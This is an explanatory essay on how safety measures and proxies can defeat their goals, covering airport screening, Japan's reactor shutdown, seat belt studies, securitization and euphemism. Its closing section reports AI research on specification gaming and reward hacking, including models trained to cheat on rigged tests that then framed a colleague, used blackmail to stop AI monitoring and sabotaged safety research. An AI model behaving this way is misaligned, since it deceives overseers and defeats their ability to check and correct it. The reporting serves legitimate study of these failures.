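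Passenger numbers fell by about 16 per cent on trips of under 500 miles from the busiest airports. Driving is most practical on short trips, so this suggests that some of those passengers drove instead.

Blalock and colleagues estimated that screening led to about 129 extra road deaths in the last quarter of 2002. They multiplied the 3.2 million trips that screening deterred by an average of 2.7 flights per trip, then by 15 extra road deaths for every million fewer passengers boarding a flight, a rate from their earlier research on the months after the attacks.

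They call their estimate of 129 deaths very rough, and it may well be too high. They assume that screening deterred 6.3 per cent of all passengers, or 3.2 million, in the last quarter of 2002, but in their own table they treat 33 of the fifty busiest airports as starting screening on 1 January 2003. The 129 is therefore better read as an estimate for a quarter with screening everywhere than as a count for late 2002. The statistical margin on the 6.3 per cent runs from about 1 to 11 per cent, which alone would put the deaths between about 30 and 230.

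The estimate of 129 deaths also seems to require too much driving. The median round trip in the study was about 3,900 kilometres. If every deterred passenger had driven that far, they would have covered 12.5 billion passenger-kilometres in total. At the 5 deaths per billion assumed earlier, 63 of them would have died. For 129 to die, the roads would have to be twice as dangerous, even if every deterred passenger drove instead of staying at home.

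The figure of 15 deaths per million is also uncertain because it comes from a period when people were both afraid of flying and annoyed by security. Simon told the Cornell Daily Sun (2005) that the team could not separate these motives in its research on road deaths. People who avoid planes out of fear may drive across the country, while those who avoid a queue may be more likely to drive only short distances.

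Other writers have nevertheless turned the estimate into an annual toll. *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11* (Schneier, 2013) quotes an essay's figure of 500 or more extra road deaths a year, and a related calculation that puts the loss at $32 billion from 2002 to 2011. The study by Blalock and colleagues can't support a figure for a decade. They could not measure the effect beyond early 2003, because once every airport was screening bags, there were no airports without screening left for comparison. They expected passengers to return gradually as airports made screening more convenient.

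Even if screening caused 500 road deaths a year, it would defeat its purpose only if it prevented fewer than 500 deaths in the air, the equivalent of about two airliners a year with 250 people on each. Bombers seem unlikely to have destroyed that many planes, but few people would have predicted the attacks of 2001 either. Screening may also deter attackers, and deterred attacks leave no record. Screening very probably led some people to drive who then died on the road, but nobody has measured how many deaths it prevented, so we don't know whether it caused more deaths than it prevented.

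### Japan without its reactors

In March 2011 a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan and caused several reactors to melt down. By May 2012 Japan had shut down all its reactors, which had supplied about 30 per cent of its electricity. Power companies burned more fossil fuel, which cost more, so electricity prices rose.

*The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) found that the higher prices led people to use less energy, and that more of them died in very cold weather as a result. The abstract of an earlier version, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), concluded that the shutdown contributed to more deaths than the accident itself, but the 2021 abstract omits that claim.

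Whether the shutdown defeated its goal depends on how the deaths from cold compare with the deaths that future accidents would have caused if the reactors had kept running. Comparing them with the deaths from the accident itself can't settle this, because shutting down other reactors afterward could not save its victims.

Fearing blackouts, the Japanese government also set targets for saving electricity and ran a large campaign to meet them. It asked households to use fans instead of air conditioning where possible, and otherwise to set the air conditioner to 28°C. The 2011 target was 15 per cent in the Tokyo area, while the Okinawa islands, which had no nuclear power, had no target. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) used differences in the targets between regions and years to see whether hot and cold weather became more deadly where the targets were higher.

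Mortality rose, especially in extreme heat. He and Tanaka estimate that the campaigns could have led to nearly 7,710 premature deaths a year. This estimate accounts for delayed deaths after hot days, and for the possibility that heat only hastens by a few days the deaths of people who were already very ill. Surveys support the explanation that people used less air conditioning. In the first summer after the accident, the average air conditioner setting in the Tokyo and Tohoku areas rose from 24.1°C to 26.4°C.

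Neidell and colleagues found no increase in summer deaths from higher prices, which seems to contradict this. He and Tanaka answer that prices explain only about 10 to 30 per cent of the fall in electricity use. Most of the fall came from appeals, information and social pressure, which a study of prices would largely miss. One can't simply add the two estimates, because He and Tanaka's covers the overall response to the campaigns.

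The 7,710 deaths have to be weighed differently when judging the energy-saving campaigns and when judging the reactor shutdown, because the alternatives differ. Once the reactors were off, the alternative to saving electricity was a greater risk of blackouts, which would have stopped air conditioners altogether in some places. To judge the campaigns, one would need to know how many people those blackouts would have killed, and whether the government could have saved as much power without discouraging cooling on the hottest days. The alternative to the shutdown was keeping the reactors running. If the shutdown caused 7,710 deaths every year for ten years, it would have had to prevent an accident that killed about 77,000 people in that decade to save as many lives as it took. A full account would also include deaths from the air pollution that the extra fossil fuel produced, which would further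 weaken the case for the shutdown. On these figures, the case that the shutdown defeated its own purpose is fairly strong, but it rests on one estimate of deaths from the campaigns and on a guess about accidents that did not happen.

The evacuation around the plant is similarly hard to judge. Japan's Reconstruction Agency attributes more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima Prefecture to the aftermath of the disaster rather than directly to the earthquake and tsunami. Many of the dead were old, and they include hospital patients and nursing-home residents who died after hurried moves. The evacuation may not have caused all of these deaths, because the earthquake and tsunami had also destroyed homes and disrupted medical care. The count also doesn't measure how many people radiation would have harmed if they had stayed. The balance of risks probably differs between groups. Moving a bedridden 85-year-old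 is dangerous, and a cancer that takes decades to develop is a small threat to that patient. A healthy child can be moved more safely and has more years in which to develop cancer, so an evacuation could kill some old people and still protect the young.

### Peltzman and the seat belt

In the mid to late 1960s, the American government required car makers to fit seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and energy-absorbing steering columns. The economist Sam Peltzman studied the results in 1975. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the conclusion he held most confidently, that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate".

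Peltzman's explanation was risk compensation. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) summarises his argument as being that drivers have a "demand for risk", and that more deaths among people outside the cars cancelled the lives that regulation saved inside them. If he was right, the rules harmed pedestrians and gave the public no overall benefit, but they did not defeat their own goal in the sense used here, because total deaths stayed the same. People who cite him as proof that safety rules increase total deaths are claiming more than he did.

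Later researchers mostly disagreed with Peltzman about how much drivers compensate for safety rules. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found that the rules had been important in reducing deaths, with little or no sign of compensation. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation, but the engineering benefits appeared to be much larger. *Buckle up or slow down?* (Chirinko and Harper, 1993) is less favourable to regulation. Chirinko and Harper thought compensation was large enough to weaken the benefit of safety rules but not to reverse it, though they could not measure it precisely.

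Most of these studies used totals for whole countries or states, where many things change at once. Seat belt laws allow a clearer test. A belt protects only the person wearing it, so if belted drivers take more risks, deaths among pedestrians and others outside the car should rise as belt use rises. In the invented country above, those deaths rose from 20 to 22.

Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, looked for risk compensation using data on belt use in every American state. They found no significant support for it, and overall deaths fell as more people wore belts, which counts against the idea that the laws defeated their purpose. Deaths fell significantly less than the government's road safety agency had assumed, but this isn't good evidence for Peltzman's theory, because the agency may have overestimated the benefit of belts. There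 may still have been a small amount of compensation, since a statistically insignificant result doesn't rule it out.

*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson et al., 2023) first reproduced Cohen and Einav's finding that seat belt laws reduced deaths among vehicle occupants by 4 to 6 per cent. It then added 22 more years of data and used a newer method, because the older one can mislead when a law's effects differ between states or change over time. FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, an entry in a register of replications, gives the updated estimate as a 5 to 9 per cent reduction for "primary" laws, which let police stop a driver solely for not wearing a belt.

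Some drivers do seem to compensate fully for safety improvements. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimated that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer from 1963 to 1973, so the changes left driver casualties the same on average. Racing drivers gain much more from extra speed than commuters, who save a minute or two and may get a fine. This could explain why seat belt laws turned out better.

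### "It will only make things worse"

The economist Albert Hirschman thought people predict this kind of failure far too readily. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), he examined two centuries of arguments against reform, including attacks on the French Revolution, on votes for ordinary people and on the welfare state. Opponents repeatedly claimed that a reform would worsen the condition it was supposed to improve, for example that help for the poor would create more poverty. Hirschman called this the *perversity thesis*. He distinguished it from the *futility thesis*, that a reform will change nothing, and the *jeopardy thesis*, that it will endanger some earlier achievement. Peltzman's conclusion about cars is a futility claim, although people often repeat it as a perversity claim.

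Hirschman accepted that reforms sometimes backfire, but he objected to treating this as the normal result, which critics could assert without evidence. Arguing that a reform will backfire is attractive because critics can share the reformer's goal, without opposing safety or defending the people who profit from dangerous cars. It also sounds clever because it points to an effect the reformers missed. But a surprising mechanism is only a reason to investigate. In 1975 it was reasonable to guess that belted drivers would speed, and researchers who investigated found that seat belt laws saved lives.

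Hirschman's objection suggests that a critic who says a policy defeats its own goal should have to give a specific account of what would have happened without it. A comparison with the disaster that prompted the policy is no substitute. The critic also has to count all the deaths the policy affects, including those recorded in some other agency's statistics, and show that the policy causes more deaths than it prevents. Showing that a safety measure killed some people is not enough, because a measure that kills 100 and saves 1,000 is still worth having unless a better one is available.

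This test is demanding, and a safety measure may cause more deaths than it prevents even if the evidence fails the test. Baggage screening could have done more harm than good, though nobody can prove it. But defenders who claim that screening saves lives need to support that with the same calculation, including the road deaths.

Peltzman also criticized a 1962 law that required the US Food and Drug Administration to approve claims about a new drug's effectiveness before a company could sell it. According to Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences*, he argued in 1973 that the cost of delaying new drugs outweighed any benefit by orders of magnitude. It is plausible that the agency would be too slow. Patients who die waiting for a drug rarely appear in statistics, while a harmful drug on the market is a scandal for the agency that approved it. But comparing costs and benefits is not the same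 as counting lives. To show that the law killed more people than it saved, a critic would have to estimate how many patients died during the additional delay who would have lived with the drug, then subtract the number the law saved by keeping them from relying on drugs that didn't work.

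## How can the words "peace" and "safety" stand in for the goal?

Few people who vote on a safety measure have worked out how many lives it will save. They have a speech, the bill and its title, and perhaps a short briefing, so they often have to decide by whether the measure sounds like it protects people. Anyone who wants their approval therefore has a reason to call a proposal a safety measure, whatever it does.

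The contents of a law can fit the purpose in its title only loosely. In October 2001, six weeks after the attacks of 11 September, the US Senate passed the USA PATRIOT Act by 98 votes to 1. Its full title ended with "Appropriate Tools Required to Intercept and Obstruct Terrorism". Under one provision, courts could let investigators search a property and tell the owner only afterwards. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reported in 2014 that investigators had made 11,129 requests under this provision in a single year. Only 51 concerned terrorism, and most concerned drugs. The text of the law openly covered other crimes, so these figures don't prove that anyone deceived the senators, nor can we tell from them whether the law saved lives.

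### A word in place of a number

In cases like this, the word "safety" is a proxy. The audience is the regulator, and it uses the word to decide which speakers get its votes, money and powers. Speakers who win approval get to speak again, so a party that promotes whoever wins votes may fill up with people who see a danger to the public in everything. All of them may believe what they say.

Goodhart's law can apply to words as well as measures, because Goodhart's original wording was about any "statistical regularity", which only requires two things that tend to go together. If people who call a proposal a safety measure are usually right, the label is informative in the same way as a count. It can even be coded as a number, with 1 for every proposal that carries the label and 0 for every other. John and colleagues also allow for proxies that nobody writes down as a number. Their definition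 includes any "cue or signal" in biology, and they give voting as a case where researchers have to infer the underlying scale from people's choices.

Words differ from counts in at least two ways. A count can keep rising, as when a city pays for more and more rat tails, but a bill either has "safety" in its title or doesn't. Once every sponsor uses the word, a speaker who wants to stand out needs a stronger one, such as "survival". Speakers can also change what counts as safety, whereas the residents of Hanoi could farm rats but couldn't change what counted as a tail.

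### What an audience can infer from a label

Suppose 100 proposals come before a legislature, and 50 of them would make people safer. The sponsors of 45 of these call them safety measures, and so do the sponsors of 5 of the other 50. Then:

chance that a labelled proposal serves safety = 45 / (45 + 5) = 90%

Legislators who notice this will start to approve whatever has the label, and sponsors will notice that too. Once the sponsors of the other 50 proposals use the label just as often, for 45 of them, the chance falls to 45 / 90, or 50 per cent, which is what the legislators would have guessed without the label.

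So far they have only lost information, like the employers who can't tell students apart by their degrees. Whether they also do harm depends on what the other proposals do. Suppose each good proposal saves 10 lives and each of the others causes 10 deaths by taking money from something better. A legislature that approves everything with the label then saves a net 400 lives when the label is 90 per cent reliable, and none when it is 50 per cent reliable.

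The number of proposals may not stay the same, though. If the label gets bills passed, people with other aims will write more bills. Suppose they now bring 150 instead of 50, and again label 90 per cent of them:

chance that a labelled proposal serves safety = 45 / (45 + 135) = 25%

Approving every labelled proposal now leads to 900 more deaths than approving none. As with rat farms, rewarding the proxy has produced more of what the regulator wanted to avoid. Legislators who could see the deaths would stop trusting the label long before this point. But if the deaths appear in another agency's statistics, or only years later, legislators may keep voting for proposals that carry the label.

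### Why the label tends to lose its meaning

Economists call a claim *cheap talk* if the speaker loses nothing by making it. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), an audience can learn nothing from such a claim if the speaker wants the same decision whatever the facts are. A minister who wants a bill passed whether or not it protects anyone is in that position. In the example above, the label can therefore stay 90 per cent reliable only if something restrains the sponsors of the other proposals, such as conscience, fear of exposure or a wish to be believed next time.

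Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a speaker who knows the exact truth, but whose interests only partly match the audience's, reveals only a range in which the truth lies. They also found, under some further assumptions, that the audience does better when the two sides' preferences are more alike.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Threats range from 0 to 100, every level is equally likely, and only the minister knows the level. The legislature wants to grant powers that exactly match the threat, but the minister always wants 10 points more. If legislators believed exact reports, the minister would add 10 to each one, so exact reports can't last, but a choice between two words can. The minister says "minor" for threats below 30 and "grave" for those above, and legislators respond with the average of each range, 15 or 65. A minister who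 faces a threat of exactly 30 wants powers of 40, which is 25 points from either response. For any smaller threat, the minister wants powers closer to 15 than to 65, and so prefers to say "minor".

If the minister wants 20 points more than the legislature, the dividing line drops to 10, and the word "grave" covers nine-tenths of all threats. If the gap is 25 points or more, no word is informative. If it is only 2 points, the two sides can use five words with distinct meanings. We should therefore expect a conflict of interest to lead to overuse of "grave", even if the minister has some concern for the public and the legislators are not foolish.

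Speakers also differ in how good they are at sounding right. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) distinguish an agent's *natural action*, what the agent would do if nobody were judging, from *gaming ability*, how easily the agent can improve on that action for show. As the stakes rise, observers learn more about gaming ability and less about natural actions. Adding observers can leave the existing ones less informed. For instance, a safety engineer may report less frankly to a committee once it broadcasts its hearings.

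How far should an audience rely on such claims? Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, offer a model that fits the legislature well:

claim = real safety + weight × skill

approval = weight × claim

The weight is how strongly approval depends on the claim. Suppose that real safety and skill at presentation are unrelated, that both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and that the legislature wants its approval to match real safety. The claims then reflect skill as much as safety. If the legislature takes them at face value, the weight is 1 and the average squared error of its approval is 1, the same as if it ignored them.

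Legislators who notice this will rely on claims less. Skill then brings less advantage, so claims become more accurate and warrant somewhat more trust. The adjustments settle at a weight of about 0.68, where legislators' trust in claims matches the claims' reliability, and the average error is about 0.32. Holding the weight at 0.59 instead lowers the error to about 0.29. Frankel and Kartik prove more generally that an audience should commit to trusting claims less than their current accuracy would justify, since the claims are accurate partly because of that distrust. The commitment is hard to keep because, at a weight of 0.59, the claims are accurate enough to justify a weight of about 0.74, so each new speaker will seem to merit an exception.

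### When survival is at stake

The most powerful claim of this kind is that something will not survive unless the audience acts. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde built their theory of *securitization* around this claim in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998).

A speaker, usually a minister, general or other person with authority, names something that has to survive, such as a state, a nation's identity, an economy or a species. The speaker then argues that this object faces an existential threat, that ordinary politics is too slow to deal with the threat, and that no other issue will matter if the object is lost. So far this is only a *securitizing move*. The issue becomes securitized when an audience accepts the argument, which allows the speaker to break rules that would otherwise apply. Governments have used this freedom to detain people without trial, censor the press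 and spend money in secret.

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde treat the word "security" as a speech act, meaning that saying it performs an action, as saying "I promise" makes a promise. They therefore study how a speaker persuades an audience to treat something as a threat, not whether the threat is real. They generally prefer *desecuritization*, which returns an issue to normal debate and bargaining.

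Their theory explains why a claim about survival can be an especially bad proxy. The rules that an audience agrees to suspend often include the ones that would expose a false claim. In the model of the Colombian army, false reports were worth making where courts were weak. A speaker who wins emergency powers may be able to weaken the courts, the press and the legislature at once, with the audience's consent.

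### Floyd's reply

The political scientist Rita Floyd thinks that securitization can be justified. As Rataj summarises her argument in a Central European University thesis, securitization would be objectionable if there were no real threats, but there are. A theory that covers only how speakers construct threats can't help a government decide how to respond to a real one. During a lethal epidemic, many people could die if the audience rejected every appeal to survival because speakers often abuse such appeals.

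In E-International Relations' *Interview*, Floyd also says that many securitizations are merely rhetorical, consisting of a claim about a threat and an audience's mostly tacit consent. Full securitization requires a change in behaviour as well, as when states responded to Covid-19.

Her *just securitization theory* borrows its form from the ethics of war. A government may begin to securitize an issue only if it meets these conditions:

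- **Just cause.** There is a real existential threat to something that deserves protection. In her *Symposium introduction*, Floyd writes that human beings are valuable in themselves, while states and ecosystems qualify only through what they do for human needs. A political order must also respect the needs of outsiders.
- **Right intention.** The speaker sincerely intends to protect the object that the speaker named.
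- **Proportionality.** The expected good is greater than the expected harm.
- **Chance of success.** Securitization is more likely to deal with the threat than less harmful alternatives are.

Floyd (2019), in *Just Conduct in Securitization*, sets further conditions on what the government then does, ruling out security measures that exceed the threat or target another issue. On this view, a government that had justified secret searches solely by the danger of terrorism could not later use them mainly against drug dealers. In a later work, *When is securitization morally required*, Floyd argues that securitization can't be obligatory unless it is also the last resort.

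Proportionality comes close to the test for self-defeat, but it is judged on forecasts rather than results. A government can meet all of Floyd's conditions and still leave people less safe if its reasonable forecasts turn out wrong. More awkwardly, speakers can learn to recite the conditions. If an audience approves whatever a minister calls proportionate and likely to succeed, those phrases become proxies too. The conditions help only if someone other than the speaker checks them, and in an emergency the speaker can say there is no time to check.

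### When the word changes its meaning

So far "safety" has kept one meaning, and speakers have differed only in whether they applied it correctly. A word's meaning can also change, as the American philosopher Charles Stevenson described in *Persuasive Definitions* (1938). Many words have a descriptive meaning and an emotional charge. A persuasive definition changes what the word describes but keeps the charge. In one of Stevenson's examples, people in a community admire "culture", by which they mean wide reading and acquaintance with the arts. Someone who values imagination more tells them that the "true" meaning of culture is imaginative sensitivity. If they accept this, they transfer their admiration to imaginative sensitivity. Stevenson adds that the speaker's purpose may be conscious or unconscious.

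The word "peace" can also stop referring to the goal people value. Most people approve of peace because they picture an end to killing. A government that defines true peace as the defeat of the enemy can use the word to ask them to approve of a longer war. It can do this without lying about the expected result, so a legislator who checks every factual claim will find nothing wrong.

The best-known example comes from George Orwell's *Politics and the English Language* (1946), which describes aircraft bombarding defenceless villages and soldiers driving out the inhabitants and machine-gunning the cattle, and adds that "this is called *pacification*". Orwell thought that people need such phrases when they want to name things without calling up pictures of them. The word is a euphemism that hides the violence, but it also works like a persuasive definition, because it gives the violence the good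 associations of peace. American officials later used the same word in South Vietnam for a rural programme that included clinics and village militias as well as armed force, so readers can't tell from the word alone what the people who used it were doing.

Critics of that war often quote an American officer as saying, "We had to destroy the village in order to save it." The wording is wrong and the source is uncertain. In February 1968 Peter Arnett, a reporter for the Associated Press, wrote from Ben Tre, a provincial capital in the Mekong Delta, about the decision to bomb and shell the town to drive out the Viet Cong. He quoted an unnamed major as saying, "It became necessary to destroy the town to save it." An officer who had been in Ben Tre later suggested that the sentence distorted something he had said. The destruction is well documented. The quotation is good evidence of how the war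 came to look to its opponents, but weak evidence of how any commander reasoned. If the major did say it, by "save" he must have meant keeping the town out of Viet Cong hands, not keeping it intact.

### How sincere people come to serve the word

A speaker who defines peace as victory may be deceiving the audience, but many people who redefine a goal in this way seem to believe what they say. The American sociologist Robert Merton offered an explanation in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940). An office works only if its staff follow the rules reliably, so it teaches them to respect the rules and rewards them when they do. Eventually they value the rules for their own sake and apply them even where doing so defeats the rules' purpose. Merton called this the *displacement of goals*, and John and colleagues list it among the concepts related to Goodhart's law.

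One of his examples was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who had flown over the South Pole with the explorer Richard Byrd. Officials refused him American citizenship because he had interrupted the required five years of continuous residence in the United States by going to Antarctica with Byrd's American expedition. The officials gained nothing by refusing him. They were conscientiously applying a rule meant to identify people with real ties to the country. Similarly, staff in a department of security can come to treat whatever strengthens the department as a gain in security.

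The accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler ran experiments on a related effect, which they called *surrogation*. The website The Inexact Sciences describes it as managers losing sight of a strategic target in favour of the measure meant to represent it. In 2012 the researchers reported that participants playing managers were more inclined to treat a measure as the strategy when they were paid by that measure alone, and that paying them by several measures reduced this tendency. In 2013 they reported that people who had helped to choose the strategy were less prone to it. This is direct evidence that a reward can change how people think about a goal, as well as how hard they work for it. But the experiments used numbers, in invented companies, over a short time, so the effect may not be as strong for words or over a career in government.

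Surrogation is a mistake about what a measure represents. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a deeper change, *value capture*, which alters what a person wants. Someone with rich and subtle values enters an institution that offers a simplified version of them, usually as a number, and begins to reason from that version instead. A person who buys a step counter to become healthier may end up caring about steps, even on a day when a sore knee needs rest. A slogan can have the same effect as a number if it is simple enough and enough people repeat it. Neth agrees that something goes wrong in these cases but replies that proxies also let people make decisions when their true values are too complicated to measure. For example, a relief worker who had to settle the full meaning of peace before each decision would get little done.

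Decent people can go on doing visible harm for the sake of peace. The psychologist Albert Bandura studied this problem under the name of *moral disengagement*. He argued that people normally hold back from cruelty because they would condemn themselves for it, and that certain habits of thought remove this restraint. One is moral justification, in which people tell themselves that the harm serves a worthy cause. Another is euphemistic language. Bandura cites a 1975 experiment by Edward Diener and colleagues, in which adults behaved more aggressively towards another person when they thought of their actions as a game than as aggression.

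These habits can help a policy defeat its own purpose because they dull discomfort, which is also a source of information. An officer who feels sick at the sight of a burned village has a reason to ask whether burning it helped. He is less likely to ask if he can tell himself that the burning is pacification.

### Telling sincere speakers from cynical ones

A safety bill that causes deaths may defeat the goal of the legislators who voted for it to save lives, even if it doesn't defeat the goal of a minister who never cared about safety. For the legislators, the label "safety" has failed whether or not the minister was sincere. The minister's sincerity still affects what they do next, because a sincere minister might respond to evidence, whereas a cynical one has to be outvoted or replaced.

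Other speakers neither know nor care whether what they say is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this *bullshit* and considered it a greater enemy of truth than lying. Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra (2024) question that view. An audience can allow for an informed speaker who slightly distorts the truth, so perhaps it can also allow for one who may know nothing.

Much of what people offer as proof of bad faith is useless, because sincere speakers would have behaved the same way. American leaders were wrong about Iraq's weapons, for example, but that alone doesn't show that they were lying. Benefiting from a claim doesn't prove bad faith either, since sincere politicians also want to win. Likewise, speaking with passion doesn't prove sincerity.

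Private documents are much better evidence, because they were not written to win over the public. In a March 1965 memorandum, John McNaughton, an assistant to Robert McNamara, weighted America's aims in South Vietnam: 70 per cent for avoiding a humiliating defeat, 20 per cent for keeping territory out of Chinese hands, and 10 per cent for a better, freer life for the South Vietnamese. The public heard far more about freedom and peace. But these were one official's weights, and they included some concern for the South Vietnamese, so such a document is more likely to show mixed motives than pure cynicism.

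A proposal's history can also help. If its sponsors have wanted the same powers for years and given a different reason each time, the latest danger is probably not the real reason. Even then, they may have sincerely believed in the powers all along.

The most widely available evidence of a speaker's sincerity is how he responds to an offer to test whether the measure works. Suppose that half of all speakers are sincere, and that 80 per cent of sincere speakers and 40 per cent of cynical ones would accept an independent evaluation. Accepting would then raise the chance that a speaker is sincere from 50 to 67 per cent, and refusing would lower it to 25 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the two groups may differ less in practice, because a sincere person who has come to identify the measure with safety itself may see no need to test it and may regard anyone who asks for a test as an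 opponent of safety.

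## Do AI systems fail in the same way?

Like the officials in Hanoi, developers who train an AI system can rarely reward what they want. They may want truthful answers or working software, but they have to reward a score from human raters, another AI system or an automatic test. Sometimes the system raises its score in a way that meets the literal objective but not the developers' intent. Researchers call this *specification gaming*, or *reward hacking* when the objective is a training reward. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, separate it from misuse because it can happen even when everyone involved means well.

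In 2020, Victoria Krakovna and her colleagues at DeepMind published a list of examples that includes a simulated robot hand trained to grasp a ball. People compared short clips and chose the one that looked more like a grasp, and training reinforced the movements they preferred. The hand ended up hovering between the camera and the ball, so it only appeared to be holding the ball. This was easier than grasping and earned the same reward. Here the training process was the regulator, the hand's control program was the agent, and the viewers' approval was the proxy.

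### How far can training push a reward?

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures what happens to a goal as a system is optimized harder for a proxy. It studies *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common way of training chatbots. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a second program, the *reward model*, to predict these choices by scoring answers. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly. The reward model's score is the proxy, and the goal is an answer that people would prefer.

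Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, because checking the goal at every stage would have required a great many new human judgements. They treated the gold model's preferences as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. The gold model was two thousand times the size of the smallest proxy. They then optimised a language model against one of the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

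They applied pressure in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the proxy picks the best. In *reinforcement learning*, training changes the language model itself, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In both cases they recorded how far the answers had moved from what the original model would have written. Their measure of distance, d, is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard way of comparing two probability distributions. If the original model's true reward is set at zero, these curves fit the results:

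best-of-n: true reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d × (α − β × log d)

α describes how fast the answers improve at first, and β how fast the improvement wears off. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after looking at values of n up to 1,000. They then tested it up to 60,000, and it still held.

A little calculus shows where true reward peaks. Under best-of-n the peak is at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Under reinforcement learning the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain has gone at about 2.7 times that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n gives:

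| Distance, d | Answers to choose from, n | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

The proxy score keeps rising throughout, much as happiness did while beauty declined. A developer who picks from 22,000 answers does much more work than one who picks from six and gets no better a result, though it is still better than the original model's. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls the range where more proxy reward means less true reward *overoptimisation*, and in this example it starts at d = 2. The policy defeats its goal only beyond d = 4, where the answers become worse than the original model's. The formulas imply that this point always exists, but a developer may never reach it.

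Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to extremal failure, one of Manheim and Garrabrant's mechanisms, because independent noise alone would not normally cause it. For example, if longer answers were always better in the reward model's training examples, the model may score length itself, even for answers far longer than any in those examples. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised models produce very long answers where short ones would have been better.

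Bigger reward models and more comparisons labelled by the gold model delayed or softened the decline. A larger language model did not exploit the proxy more. It started with better answers and gained less, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance. This comparison covered only two model sizes, and Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could.

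Their experiment also can't reproduce the robot hand's failure, because the people watching the hand were wrong, while the gold model is right by definition. In ordinary training, the reward model adds its own errors to those in the human judgements it imitates.

### More routes to a score

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* notes that researchers have found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model to give scores.

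Developers have also turned to rewards that look harder to game, such as those based on whether a program passes its tests or a sum has the right answer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), points out that such checks are objective but narrow. If only the final answer counts, a lucky guess with invented reasoning earns the same reward as a careful proof.

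Their survey sorts the routes to an undeserved score by what the system exploits:

- **Surface features.** Answers become longer, more flattering or better formatted, because raters tend to like that.
- **Reasoning.** The system reaches the rewarded answer by a shortcut and skips the work.
- **The judge.** The system exploits the blind spots of whatever model or person gives the score.
- **The environment.** The system interferes with the tests, tools or records through which people check its work.

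Wang and colleagues expect systems to move down this list as they become more capable and developers optimise harder. Their explanation, the *Proxy Compression Hypothesis*, is that a reward compresses many different things people value into a single score, so very different behaviour can earn the same reward. This is close to the theorem on omitted features. The hypothesis organises the known cases well, but the survey in places calls reward hacking inevitable, which a hypothesis can't establish.

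### Does cheating spread?

Experiments since 2025 suggest that language models that learn to cheat at one task tend to be less honest in others, whereas a rat farmer in Hanoi might have been honest in everything else. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so correct solutions would fail. The prompts hinted at ways to pass anyway. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time.

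Jose and Stastny then used an automated auditor to look for misconduct unrelated to programming in a range of scenarios. In one further test, a model acting as a trading assistant could expand its own role by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. In another, it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system to monitor AI. Models that had learned to cheat behaved worse overall than models trained on the same problems with the loopholes closed. Similarly, in an earlier study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), models that had learned reward hacking went on to sabotage safety research.

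A surprising remedy was to say in the training prompt that reward hacking was acceptable in this case. The models still cheated on the tests, but otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never cheated. A plausible explanation is that training normally reinforces cheating together with everything the model associates with cheaters, and that permission breaks this association. The opposite seems to happen in what Bandura calls moral disengagement, where telling people that a harmful act is acceptable tends to lead them to do more harm.

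Researchers disagree about how reliable the remedy is. Golechha and colleagues (2026) also reproduced the spread of misconduct, but found no measurable benefit from permission in the models they tested. The experiments were also artificial in some ways, since the prompts pointed out the loopholes and another language model judged most of the misconduct. The experiments show that learned cheating can spread, but they don't measure how often it does in the systems companies release.

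If the behavior does spread, a bad reward will do damage beyond the task. In the employment office, a target for placements led staff to give the hardest cases less attention. If staff had also learned to falsify the accounts, the harm would have been much greater, and nobody would have found it by looking at placements.

### When the cheating reaches the yardstick

Tests of finished systems can also go wrong. METR, a nonprofit research group, estimates an AI system's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. It uses more than 100 software tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. Researchers and governments use the result as a proxy for what AI systems can do.

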